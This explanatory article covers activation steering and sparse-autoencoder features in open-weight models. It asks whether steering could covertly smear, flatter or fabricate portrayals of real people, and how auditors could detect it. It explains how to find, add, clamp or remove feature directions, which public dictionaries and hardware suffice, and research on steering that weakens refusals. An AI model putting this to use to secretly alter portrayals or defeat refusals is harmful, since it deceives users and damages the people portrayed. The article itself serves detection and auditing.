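# Steering open-weight language models to alter how they portray real people

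## How features and steering work in an open-weight model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering numbers the model computes as it runs, without changing the user's prompt. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use steering to test whether a pattern of numbers represents a concept. If it does, strengthening the pattern should bring more of the concept into the text. People outside research can use steering too, because companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter.

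Someone might steer a model to produce praise for a candidate, smears against a rival or made-up facts about a private citizen, then offer it to users who think it is the original. No known published study has steered how a model portrays a named living politician, and nobody has documented a real case. Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments on subjects such as landmarks, writing styles and refusals. How far it applies to portrayals of people depends on what those experiments change inside the model.

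### From text to activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Ordinary software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the probability of a whole text s as the product of these steps:

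p(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

Each chosen token becomes input for the next step, so a small change in the probabilities early in an answer can change everything after it.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the list has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 36 layers, according to the Qwen Team's report *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Each layer has two parts, attention and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information from one token's position to a later one's, so in a sentence about Michael Jordan, the word "plays" can receive information from "Jordan". The MLP works on each position separately.

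Neither part overwrites the list. As Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and later layers draw on that total:

new total = old total + attention output + MLP output

In most work on steering, an activation is this total at one layer and one token. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

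Steering adds an extra list of numbers to the model's own contributions in the total at one layer, and every later layer computes with the result. Information travels only forward along the text. In "The bar closes at 4", an example from Jørgensen and Hansen, the activation at "bar" cannot depend on the words that follow. An edit at a single token would therefore not affect the tokens before it, and steering software commonly applies the edit at every token.

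### Concepts as directions

A list of two numbers defines an arrow on a sheet of paper. A list of 4,096 numbers defines an arrow in 4,096-dimensional space, where lengths and angles work the same way. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in that space, and the further an activation extends along a direction, the more strongly the corresponding concept is present.

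A single neuron, which supplies one number in a layer's output, may not correspond to a single concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They think a likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly so. The overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

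Because the directions overlap a little, steering along one also pushes the model slightly along many others, and these unintended pushes grow with the strength of the steering.

Both ideas remain hypotheses. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, separates the claim that representations are linear from the stronger claim that every feature is one-dimensional. Some concepts may need several dimensions. Steering can work even if the stronger claim is false, because it needs only a direction that moves the output in the desired way, and an experimenter can test a direction by steering with it.

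### Finding a direction

The simplest method compares two sets of text. Suppose an experimenter wants a direction for warmth in restaurant reviews. They run the model on some warm reviews and some flat ones, record the activations at the same layer, average each set and subtract:

v = average activation on warm reviews − average activation on flat reviews

The result v is a steering vector. If each activation had only two numbers and the averages were (3.2, 2.6) and (2.0, 1.0), the difference would be (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 in the same direction.

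The vector also captures any other difference between the two sets. If the warm reviews happen to be longer, the vector partly represents length. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, dealt with this by testing many candidate vectors for refusing requests. They produced the candidates by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, at every layer and several token positions. They excluded any vector that failed to cause refusals of harmless requests when added, or that changed the model's output on harmless requests by more than a small amount when removed. From the rest, they chose the vector whose removal did most to stop the model refusing harmful requests.

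Subtracting averages requires knowing in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to copy the first network's activations by way of a long list of features, few of which may be active at once. It has an encoder and a decoder:

encoder: f = σ(Ex + b)

decoder: x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the activation and x̂ the copy. E and D are tables of learned numbers, b and c are learned offsets, and σ turns negative values into zero. The list f has one entry for each feature, and it is many times longer than x. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, so the decoder amounts to a claim that an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is:

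x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make this quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises as more features are active or as they become more active, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread every concept over thousands of features and still copy perfectly. The penalty encourages it to devote a feature to something that recurs, such as a place name or a programming error. Newer designs get sparsity in other ways. The penalty used by He and colleagues depends on the number of active features, whatever their size, and the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* keep only the 50 or 100 largest activations.

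The features have no labels at first. To label them, a researcher can compare how active each one is on two contrasting sets of text, or give another language model the passages on which a feature is most active and ask for a short description. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features of Gemma 2, a Google model, by matching them against user tags on Stack Exchange posts. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, the features they picked this way steered much better than features with the existing machine-written labels. Bad labels may therefore explain some of SAE steering's reputation for weakness.

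An SAE's copy is also imperfect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three public SAEs on the small Gemma 2 2B left 12 to 23 per cent of the variance unexplained, while six on Llama 3.1 8B left 32 to 42 per cent. Whatever the model represents in that remainder has no entry in the dictionary. An active feature also does not always affect the answer. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes how two features can both be active on a prompt while only one of them contributes to the output. Establishing a feature's effect therefore requires changing it and observing the result, as well as reading its label.

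### Four ways to edit an activation

Once someone has a direction, they can add it, clamp it, remove it or scale it. People often call all four "steering", but their effects differ.

Let the activation be h = (3, 1) and the feature direction be d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection p measures how far h extends along d:

p = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

A second activation, h = (4, −3), comes from a text in which the concept is absent. Its projection is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.

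| Operation | Rule | Result for h = (3, 1) | Result for h = (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 4d | h + 4d | (5.4, 4.2) | (6.4, 0.2) |
| Clamping to 5 | h + (5 − p)d | (4.44, 2.92) | (7, 1) |
| Removal | h − pd | (1.44, −1.08) | (4, −3), no change |
| Scaling by 2 | h + (2 − 1)pd | (4.56, 3.08) | (4, −3), no change |

Adding changes the projection by the same amount for every text, so adding 4 raises the first projection from 2.6 to 6.6 and the second from 0 to 4. Clamping changes the projection by whatever amount is needed to reach a chosen value, so clamping to 5 brings both projections to 5. Removal sets the projection to 0. Scaling multiplies it, so doubling the first projection raises it from 2.6 to 5.2.

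Adding and clamping still change the second activation, but removal and scaling do nothing because it has no component along d. Someone who wants a model to bring up a subject unprompted therefore has to add or clamp. Removal and scaling can make the model play a subject down, or dwell on it more where it already comes up. They should leave answers on unrelated matters much as they were, which should make the alteration harder to notice.

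The projection is a simplification. In a real SAE the feature's activation comes from the encoder, with its own weights, offset and threshold, and the two numbers can disagree. Jørgensen and Hansen set out the usual procedure for clamping. The software runs the activation through the SAE and notes the reconstruction error, x − x̂. It then replaces the chosen feature's value with the target, decodes the edited list and adds the error back, so that the part the SAE failed to copy survives. The algebra collapses to a short formula:

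x′ = x + (target − fᵢ)dᵢ

If the encoder gives the feature a value of 0 in the first example, even though the projection is 2.6, clamping the feature to 5 adds 5d and yields (6, 5) instead of (4.44, 2.92).

*Qwen-Scope* demonstrates such edits with two small examples. In the first, a Qwen3 model had answered an English prompt with stray Chinese text. The Qwen Team found a highly active feature for Chinese and suppressed it, and the stray text disappeared. In the second, the team activated a feature for classical Chinese while the model continued a modern story, and the prose took on a classical style with the storyline intact. The second example is more suggestive for portrayal because the edit changed the style of the text while leaving its content largely the same. Both are single illustrations, given without a success rate.

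He and colleagues measured how steering changed refusal rates. As they steered two Qwen3 models more strongly toward refusing, the share of harmful requests refused first rose, to between 40 and 77 per cent for the smaller model and between 90 and 95 per cent for the larger, and then fell to almost nothing. They attribute the fall to steering so strong that it disrupted the model's internal representations. Steering also made the larger model refuse about half of the harmless requests in one test set. To work, steering must be strong enough to have a visible effect but not so strong that the model breaks down, and even within that range the side effects can be large.

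### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

The best-known case of steering comes from a closed model. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* the SAEs they had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model from the American company Anthropic. Earlier work had mostly used small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one.

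They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and reconstructing the activations from these features accounted for at least 65 per cent of their variance. Roughly 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary never became active over ten million sampled tokens, which leaves some 12 million in use. The working features included ones for cities, bugs in code, sycophantic praise and famous people.

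One feature in the largest dictionary was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the bridge's name in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Anthropic reported that when researchers amplified the feature and asked the model about its physical form, the answer began "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The company then put the steered model, Golden Gate Claude, online for 24 hours. Anthropic wrote that the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll if asked how to spend ten dollars, and would write about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day if asked for a love story. This behavior came from amplifying the feature, without hidden instructions or retraining.

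The demonstration established that a direction found without supervision can change a large commercial model's behaviour on almost any topic. It is weaker evidence about subtle steering, because Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to ten times its highest normal value. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the feature's label fits only such extremes, since Anthropic's own scoring rated the median text on which the feature was active as irrelevant to the bridge. It is therefore unclear what the feature does at ordinary strengths. A smear steered as strongly as the bridge would also appear in recipes and love stories, where people would soon notice it.

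Strong steering also makes a model worse at other tasks. Anthropic later steered 29 features of the same model at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy held up best between −5 and 5 and dropped steeply towards the ends of the range. These numbers apply only to that model and that feature dictionary, but the refusal results in Qwen3 also showed a usable middle range.

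### Public feature dictionaries and why open weights matter

Visitors to Golden Gate Claude could talk to the steered model but could not steer it themselves. A closed service normally exchanges text with its users and keeps the activations on the company's machines. In 2024, Anthropic noted that ordinary users could not do what its researchers had done when they amplified a scam-email feature and made Claude draft a scam.

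An open-weight model removes that barrier. The holder's own computer performs every addition to the residual stream, and inserting another takes a few lines of code. The developer who released the model takes no part in this and receives no record of it. The modifier can apply the edit in the serving software (the code that loads the model and runs it for users) or, in some cases, build it into the weights.

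Public dictionaries save such a person the work of training an SAE. Google DeepMind (2024) released the first large suite, Gemma Scope, with hundreds of SAEs for two Gemma 2 models. Its successor, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*, covers five sizes of Gemma 3. By late 2026 these were the main suites that anyone could download:

| Suite | Open-weight models | Features per dictionary |
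|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 | 16,000 and up |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 and up |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | 32,000 to 128,000 |

All four cover every layer of their models, while Anthropic's 2024 work covered only one. But their dictionaries are far smaller than Anthropic's largest, which has 34 million features. The widest in a comparison by He and colleagues has 256,000, which leaves less room for features as specific as a single person. Visitors to the website Neuronpedia can browse Gemma 3 features without downloading anything, using the demonstration for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

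Some dictionaries also come from a different version of the model than the one people talk to. A developer first trains a base model to continue text, then trains it further to follow instructions, and chatbots usually use the second version. Six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models. A dictionary from a base model may still work on its chat version, but a modifier would have to check. In June 2026 He and colleagues announced SAEs for the instruction-following versions of three smaller Qwen3 models and said the SAE weights would follow in the coming months.

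A model can be steered even if it has no public dictionary. A small company or university group could rent 14 data-centre graphics processors, the number He and colleagues used to train their SAEs. A steering vector made from averaged activations needs no SAE, only the model and two sets of text. Models that already have a dictionary require even less hardware. Jørgensen and Hansen originally developed their code for labelling and steering Gemma 2 features on a machine with an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

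## What counts as manipulating a portrayal

A model's portrayal of a person is the pattern of facts, tone, emphasis and omission in its answers about them over many prompts. One answer shows little of this pattern, because the software picks each token partly at random. Unaltered models treat some people more kindly than others, so a lack of neutrality does not prove tampering. To tell whether someone has tampered with a model's portrayal of a politician, an investigator needs to know how the model described that politician before.

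### Unaltered models already differ by person

The largest audit tested whether a model's judgement of a sentence changes when only the name in it changes. For *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each task, with X in place of a name. They then replaced X with the names of 984 politicians, from the far left to the far right. Every sentence contains enough evidence to determine the right label, whoever X is. In one, financial disclosures reveal that X had undisclosed business ties with firms affected by a policy, so the right label is "conflict of interest".

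For these politicians, the models had to label the sentiment of a sentence, the quality of someone's leadership, the intent of a policy (public good, populism or lobbying) and the severity of an ethical lapse. The audit also covered countries and companies. It used 16 open-weight models, three languages and four prompt formats, and produced 1.9 billion data points.

Elbouanani and colleagues computed how many standard deviations the model's labels for each name were above or below the average for all names. Politicians from the centre to the left averaged +0.040, and those on the right and far right −0.052. Women averaged +0.075 and men −0.019. Scores for individuals varied much more, from +0.55 for Jacinda Ardern to −0.87 for Donald Trump. The evidence in the sentences was the same for everyone, so these differences come from the models rather than the politicians.

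The slant also depended on the task. Far-right politicians scored −0.131 when models judged the intent of a policy, but did slightly better than everyone else on leadership.

Larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones, with an average magnitude of 0.105 compared with 0.076. Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow instructions, reduced the magnitude of the bias but did not change its direction. Elbouanani and colleagues think the training data contribute to the pattern, because it recurs in every model they tested. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, instead traces geopolitical bias to post-training, the stage that includes instruction tuning. Under either explanation, the model is already biased before anyone modifies it.

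The audit tested only which labels models chose. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, studied the descriptions models write. In late 2024 they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported, without hinting that they were interested in tone. In a new conversation, they showed each description to the model that had written it and asked how positive its author seemed about the person, on a five-point scale. They also compared the descriptions with Wikipedia summaries to catch cases where a model had confused one person with another.

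American models prompted in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Both the models' country and the prompt language differ in this comparison, so it cannot separate their effects. But American models prompted in English also differed from one another. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty.

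### Choosing a reference

Buyl and colleagues only compare these models with one another. They decline to call any of them neutral or biased, arguing that what counts as neutral depends on culture and ideology.

Comparison is also practical because judges who disagree about what counts as neutral can still agree on which of two sources is more biased. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked four models to rate encyclopedia articles about 1,394 politicians, with one article on each from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, which xAI generates with Grok. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9 per cent of the articles neutral and Anthropic's Claude only 25 per cent, although both had the same written definition of neutrality. Yet all four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia.

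Manipulation is easier to define as a shift from a stated reference than as a departure from neutrality. Someone manipulates a portrayal when they deliberately alter a model so that its answers about a person move away from that reference, and let users believe they are getting the ordinary model. The reference is usually the unaltered release, run on the same prompts with the same settings. An investigator should name the reference before looking at the results, because otherwise they could try several and report whichever makes the difference look largest.

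The definition applies to any technique, whether steering, retraining or a change to hidden instructions, as in the Grok episodes of 2025. But it has a gap when a developer builds a slant into a model's first release, because there is no earlier version to compare it with. An investigator would then have to use a weaker reference, such as how the model portrays similar people or how other models answer.

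### Four kinds of alteration

Suppose that Maren Tolvick, an invented senator, wrote a flood-insurance law, chairs the transport committee and once paid a fine for reporting a donation late. Someone could alter a model's portrayal of her in four ways:

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Smear | Arranging material, true or false, to lower a person's standing | Answers about flood insurance begin with the fine |
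| Flattery | Arranging material, true or false, to raise a person's standing | Answers call the law historic and the fine a clerical slip |
| Fabrication | Adding invented facts about a person | Answers mention a fraud conviction that never happened |
| Omission | Leaving out relevant, documented facts that the reference includes | Accounts of her career never mention the fine |

An alteration can belong to two kinds at once, because smear and flattery are defined by their effect on someone's standing, while fabrication and omission are defined by what happens to the facts. The invented conviction is both a fabrication and a smear. Leaving out the fine is an omission that flatters Tolvick, and leaving out the flood law is an omission that smears her. Some alterations have no obvious effect on her standing. If a model drops her from every list of candidates, nobody will think less of her,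 but fewer voters will hear that she is running.

A portrayal can smear someone without saying anything false. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "informational bias" for choosing, omitting or emphasising facts in ways that sway readers, and notes that every claim can be accurate. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 techniques for slanting an answer that still looks objective, including picking only the facts that suit one story, burying a point in the middle of a paragraph and giving one side more negative points than the other. The order of the facts alone can also slant an answer. "Tolvick wrote the flood law, but she paid a fine" leaves a worse impression than "Tolvick paid a fine, but she wrote the flood law".

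### Errors, opinions, satire and role-play

An unaltered model may credit Tolvick with an award she never won. If nobody intended this, it is an error, even if it looks like a fabrication. The output alone may not show whether the false claim was intentional. Error is the likelier explanation if the reference model makes similar mistakes about other little-known senators at a similar rate. If only the altered model makes such mistakes, and only about Tolvick, someone probably intended them.

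Intent can be hard to establish because steering has side effects. Steering a model to give shorter answers might also make it stop mentioning the flood law. The omission is an accident at first, but a modifier who learns of it and keeps the model in service has a weaker excuse.

An opinion, such as the view that the flood law was a mistake, is not a fabrication, since no record could refute it. A harsh opinion is not necessarily biased either. Phan and colleagues give the example of a person who hates cats but dislikes all animals equally, and so has no particular bias against cats. Similarly, a model smears Tolvick through opinion if someone has altered it to be scathing only about her laws, but not if it is equally scathing about every senator's.

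Satire depends on readers recognising it. A parody site could steer a model to claim that Tolvick personally causes floods, and few visitors would take this as news, but the same claim in a plain answer from a general-purpose assistant would be a fabrication. In role-play, the user's request produces the shift. If someone asks for a speech by Tolvick's bitterest rival, the unaltered reference model will also write something hostile, so hostility alone does not show that a model has been altered. Hostility that continued after the role-play ended, or went well beyond what the reference model wrote for the same prompt, would indicate an alteration.

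Telling users that a model has been altered keeps them from being misled about which model they have. A false accusation can still harm the person accused, and whether it is defamatory is a separate legal question.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a model is harsher on Tolvick than on comparable senators, and someone deliberately steers it to be fairer. Comparing the steered model with the unaltered release would show that her portrayal changed, but not whether the change corrected a bias or flattered her. Determining that also requires comparing her portrayal with how the model treats other senators on the same evidence. If the others average 0 on a tone scale and Tolvick scores −0.6, moving her to 0 corrects the bias, and moving her to +0.6 flatters her. The evidence has to be the same because equal scores are not always fair. If she has paid a fine and the others have not, describing all their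 records equally warmly favors her.

A correction also depends on what its maker considers balanced. Phan and colleagues retrained Qwen3-14B by rewarding political answers that fell midway between a left-leaning sample and a right-leaning one. They warn that if the samples are lopsided, the retrained model's answers will be too. A modifier who corrects the treatment of Tolvick should therefore publish the change, the standard used, and the scores before and after. Even a well-meant secret correction counts as manipulation under the definition, because users cannot check how far it went.

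In the other case, a model states only true facts about Tolvick but always leads with the fine. If a user asks whether she has ever broken a rule, the fine is the answer. If a user asks what her flood law does or who chairs the transport committee, leading with the fine is a smear, provided that the unaltered reference model leaves it out and someone deliberately caused the difference. If the reference model also leads with the fine, the portrayal may be unfair to her, but nobody has manipulated it by altering the model. This distinction matters for working out who is responsible, but much less for the harm to her reputation.

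### Measuring a portrayal

A name swap keeps a prompt fixed and changes only the person, as in the 2026 audit. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) does the same with parties, keeping the text of a parliamentary motion and changing the party said to have proposed it. GPT-4o-mini was biased against right-wing parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. Mistral-7B showed little negative bias in the Dutch and Spanish tests but strong negative bias against nearly all Norwegian parties, so a finding of little bias in one country may not hold in another.

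A model may react to the gender or nationality a name suggests as well as to the person it refers to. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) matched each of 1,319 politicians with an invented name for someone of the same gender, birth year and country. Replacing the real names with the invented ones made the models' labels more consistent but did not remove all the inconsistency, which suggests that part of the variation came from associations with the actual people.

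Swaps work only with prompts that make sense for anyone, so they cannot use the details that make a smear specific, such as Tolvick's fine. They would also miss an alteration that affects only open questions about her.

Tone scores can cover open questions. A person or another model rates how favourable each answer is. As the encyclopedia ratings showed, the result depends heavily on the judge, so the same judge should rate both versions of a model. The judge should not be the altered model, because its ratings may have shifted along with its answers. A single score also doesn't show how an answer is slanted. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the judges separately flag loaded framing, missing facts, one-sided conclusions and moral verdicts that go beyond the evidence. A tone score can still miss a fabrication in neutral wording, such as "Tolvick was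 convicted of fraud in 2019".

A fact check would catch that sentence. The auditor splits answers into single claims and looks each one up in a record, such as court files or a parliamentary register. Claims that the record contradicts may be fabrications. To find omissions, the auditor can start from the record and count how often each model mentions the fine or the flood law. Both checks work less well for private citizens, because there may be no record to consult.

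Fact checks also miss emphasis, since a true statement passes wherever it appears. Emphasis is not easy for people to judge either. Lai and colleagues had five annotators decide whether each of 594 facts from news-based answers was included in a way that could sway readers. Their agreement was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting how often each model opens with the fine avoids some of this difficulty because it requires little interpretation.

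A model that refuses to discuss any candidate before an election is following a general rule, but if it refuses only questions about Tolvick's achievements, someone may have deliberately made it omit them. Auditors should check refusal rates as well as tone, because a model can appear more balanced by becoming less useful. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its score for consistent tone across political opponents rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, while its helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4. A low refusal rate doesn't rule out manipulation, since a long answer can still leave out the most important fact.

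Comparing a person with similar people helps to distinguish a change in how the model portrays that person from a change in the whole model. Phan and colleagues compare pairs such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. But no two politicians have the same record, and choosing which ones are comparable is a political judgement. The study's 50 pairs come from American and Western debates, and other countries would need their own.

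The result can also depend on how the test is run. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models that leaned left on a Swiss political questionnaire mostly did not lean left when voting on 48 actual referendums. For Mistral and Llama models, changing the language of the question changed the answer on 42 to 50 per cent of the votes. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) changed only what the asker said about their identity. Across 30,990 responses from six models, they found that standard audits partly measure how models accommodate the person who seems to be asking. An auditor should therefore give the altered model and the reference the same questions, in the same language and from the same apparent user.

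### A worked example

The scoring method from the 2026 audit can turn such a comparison into a number. Take one sentence about Tolvick and three possible labels, worth 3 for positive, 2 for neutral and 1 for negative. Her raw score is the average label value, weighted by the probability the model gives each label:

raw score = 3 × P(positive) + 2 × P(neutral) + 1 × P(negative)

The auditor then subtracts the mean for all politicians on that sentence and divides by the standard deviation:

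normalised score = (raw score − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the reference model gives the labels probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and an altered model gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The mean for all politicians is 2.0 in the reference model, and the standard deviation is 0.2 throughout.

| Model | Tolvick's raw score | Mean for all politicians | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.9 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
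| Altered for Tolvick only | 1.5 | 2.0 | −2.5 |
| Altered for every politician | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.5 |

If the alteration affects only Tolvick, her normalised score falls by two standard deviations. If it makes the model harsher about all politicians, her normalised score stays at −0.5, because the mean falls along with her raw score. An auditor can therefore use normalised scores to detect a shift aimed at one person, but also needs the raw scores to detect one that affects everyone. A real audit would average the scores over many sentences before drawing a conclusion.

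## Whether steering can single out one person

In the worked example, Tolvick's score fell while every other politician's stayed the same. Steering may not produce such a clean result, because it changes activations that the model uses for everything it writes. A modifier who wants a smear that few people notice needs selectivity, meaning a shift in how the model portrays one person that leaves everything else unchanged. For that, four conditions have to hold at once:

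| Condition | How it could fail for Tolvick |
|---|---|
| The model represents the person separately | The only usable direction stands for senators in general |
| Changing that representation, or an evaluation linked to it, alters tone | The model brings her up more often but describes her as before |
| The effect stays confined to the person | Answers about her colleagues turn harsh too |
| The text remains fluent | Answers about her repeat or contradict themselves |

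No known study tests all four for a single person. Researchers have tested them separately, mostly on subjects other than people, so the conclusions below about portrayals are largely inferences.

### Features for individual people

Neural networks can develop parts that respond most strongly to one person. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes an early example in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. One CLIP neuron responded to photographs and caricatures of Donald Trump and to his political slogans, and more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence. Because CLIP does not write text, the neuron is evidence only about how a model recognizes people, not about how it portrays them.

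Language models also have features for individual people. Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet included features for Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. These features activated on descriptions of the person and on related history. The Thatcher feature, for example, activated on a tribute after her death and on a question about why working-class people voted for her. A feature for a politician may therefore combine the person with events and opinions that often appear alongside the name.

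One person may also correspond to several features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines sets of features, one of which groups passages in which political actors talk about Trump. The tokens that match this set best are often the verbs in those sentences rather than his name. Steering the whole set might change how the model reports statements about Trump without much changing its own description of him.

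### People without a feature

Most people are mentioned too rarely to have a feature of their own. Anthropic checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had features in its dictionaries, and found that the answer depended on how often each one appeared in the training text. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of its own feature was roughly:

threshold frequency ≈ 1 / number of working features

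For Anthropic's largest dictionary, which has about 12 million working features, the threshold is about once in 12 million tokens. If the same rule holds for a public dictionary with 128,000 features, its threshold is about once in 128,000 tokens. A senator whose name appears once in a million tokens would probably have a feature in Anthropic's dictionary but not in the public one. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic did not test the rule on people or on open-weight models.

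A dictionary trained on narrower text may be better at singling out one person. For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) trained one with only 32,768 features on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. One feature was most active on attacks on Joe Biden, which is more specific than the dictionary's small size would suggest. Such tweets often discuss politicians and their disputes, so the dictionary can represent these with features that a general dictionary would use for other subjects.

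A model can know about something without having a specific feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Anthropic found features for only about 60 per cent of them in its largest dictionary. A model can identify a subject by combining broader features. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City. The model might represent Tolvick through features for senators, flood insurance and her home state. Steering any one of these would also affect other people, which makes a little-known senator harder to single out than a president.

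Subtracting averaged activations does not require a dictionary, but it works only if the model processes texts about Tolvick differently from texts about other senators. If the training data contained very little about a private citizen, the method may find little beyond the tokens of the name, and the model has little stored portrayal to alter. This gives such people only limited protection, because the model can still guess when a user asks about them.

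### Labels and causal effects

A feature labeled with Tolvick's name might be useless for changing what the model writes about her, because the label would usually reflect the texts that activate the feature rather than its effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish input features, which track patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which make particular words more likely in the text it writes.

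Arad and colleagues measured a feature's effect on the output by amplifying it while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and checking how much the probability of words associated with the feature rose. They scored 6,800 features from two Gemma 2 models, and few scored highly as both input and output features. One feature was strongly active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it further made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying an output feature for hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Steering became two to three times as effective when they discarded features with low output scores.

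But part of this evidence concerns how often the model mentions a subject rather than how it describes that subject. In their own tests on Gemma, success depended on how many words associated with the feature appeared in the text. A Tolvick feature could score well by making the model repeat her name. Golden Gate Claude likewise mentioned the bridge constantly, but that doesn't show that it described the bridge more or less favourably.

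Chawla and Dhiman (2026) encountered this difference between mentions and tone in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*. They wanted a chatbot character in Qwen3.5-4B to sound guarded towards the person it was texting. They first tried four single neurons that others had published as ways to give a model a certain manner. One, called "Partner", inserted words such as "partner" without changing the character's attitude.

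They then wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, and looked for a neuron whose activation differed between the two kinds. Amplifying the neuron they chose did change the tone. Three other language models rated how distant the replies were, from 1 to 5, without knowing which had been steered:

| Condition | Average distance, range over the three raters |
|---|---|
| No steering | 1.08 to 1.17 |
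| Random neurons amplified equally | 1.17 to 2.00 |
| Chosen neuron amplified | 2.58 to 2.96 |

The comparison with random neurons is needed because any strong steering can make a reply vaguer, which a rater could mistake for coolness. Each average for the chosen neuron comes from only 27 replies, and when a person compared replies blind, many pairs seemed about equally distant in tone. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that steering can alter tone without inserting a topic. But the attitude it altered was towards the user, and it did not test whether steering can change the attitude towards a third person, which a smear would require.

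A feature's effect can also change with the strength of steering. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a feature of a small Qwen3 model that was active when the model wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal feelings. They had labelled the feature "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5 per cent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature reduced the share to 34.4 per cent, and doubling the strength reduced it to zero. The model instead wrote about being "deep in contemplation".

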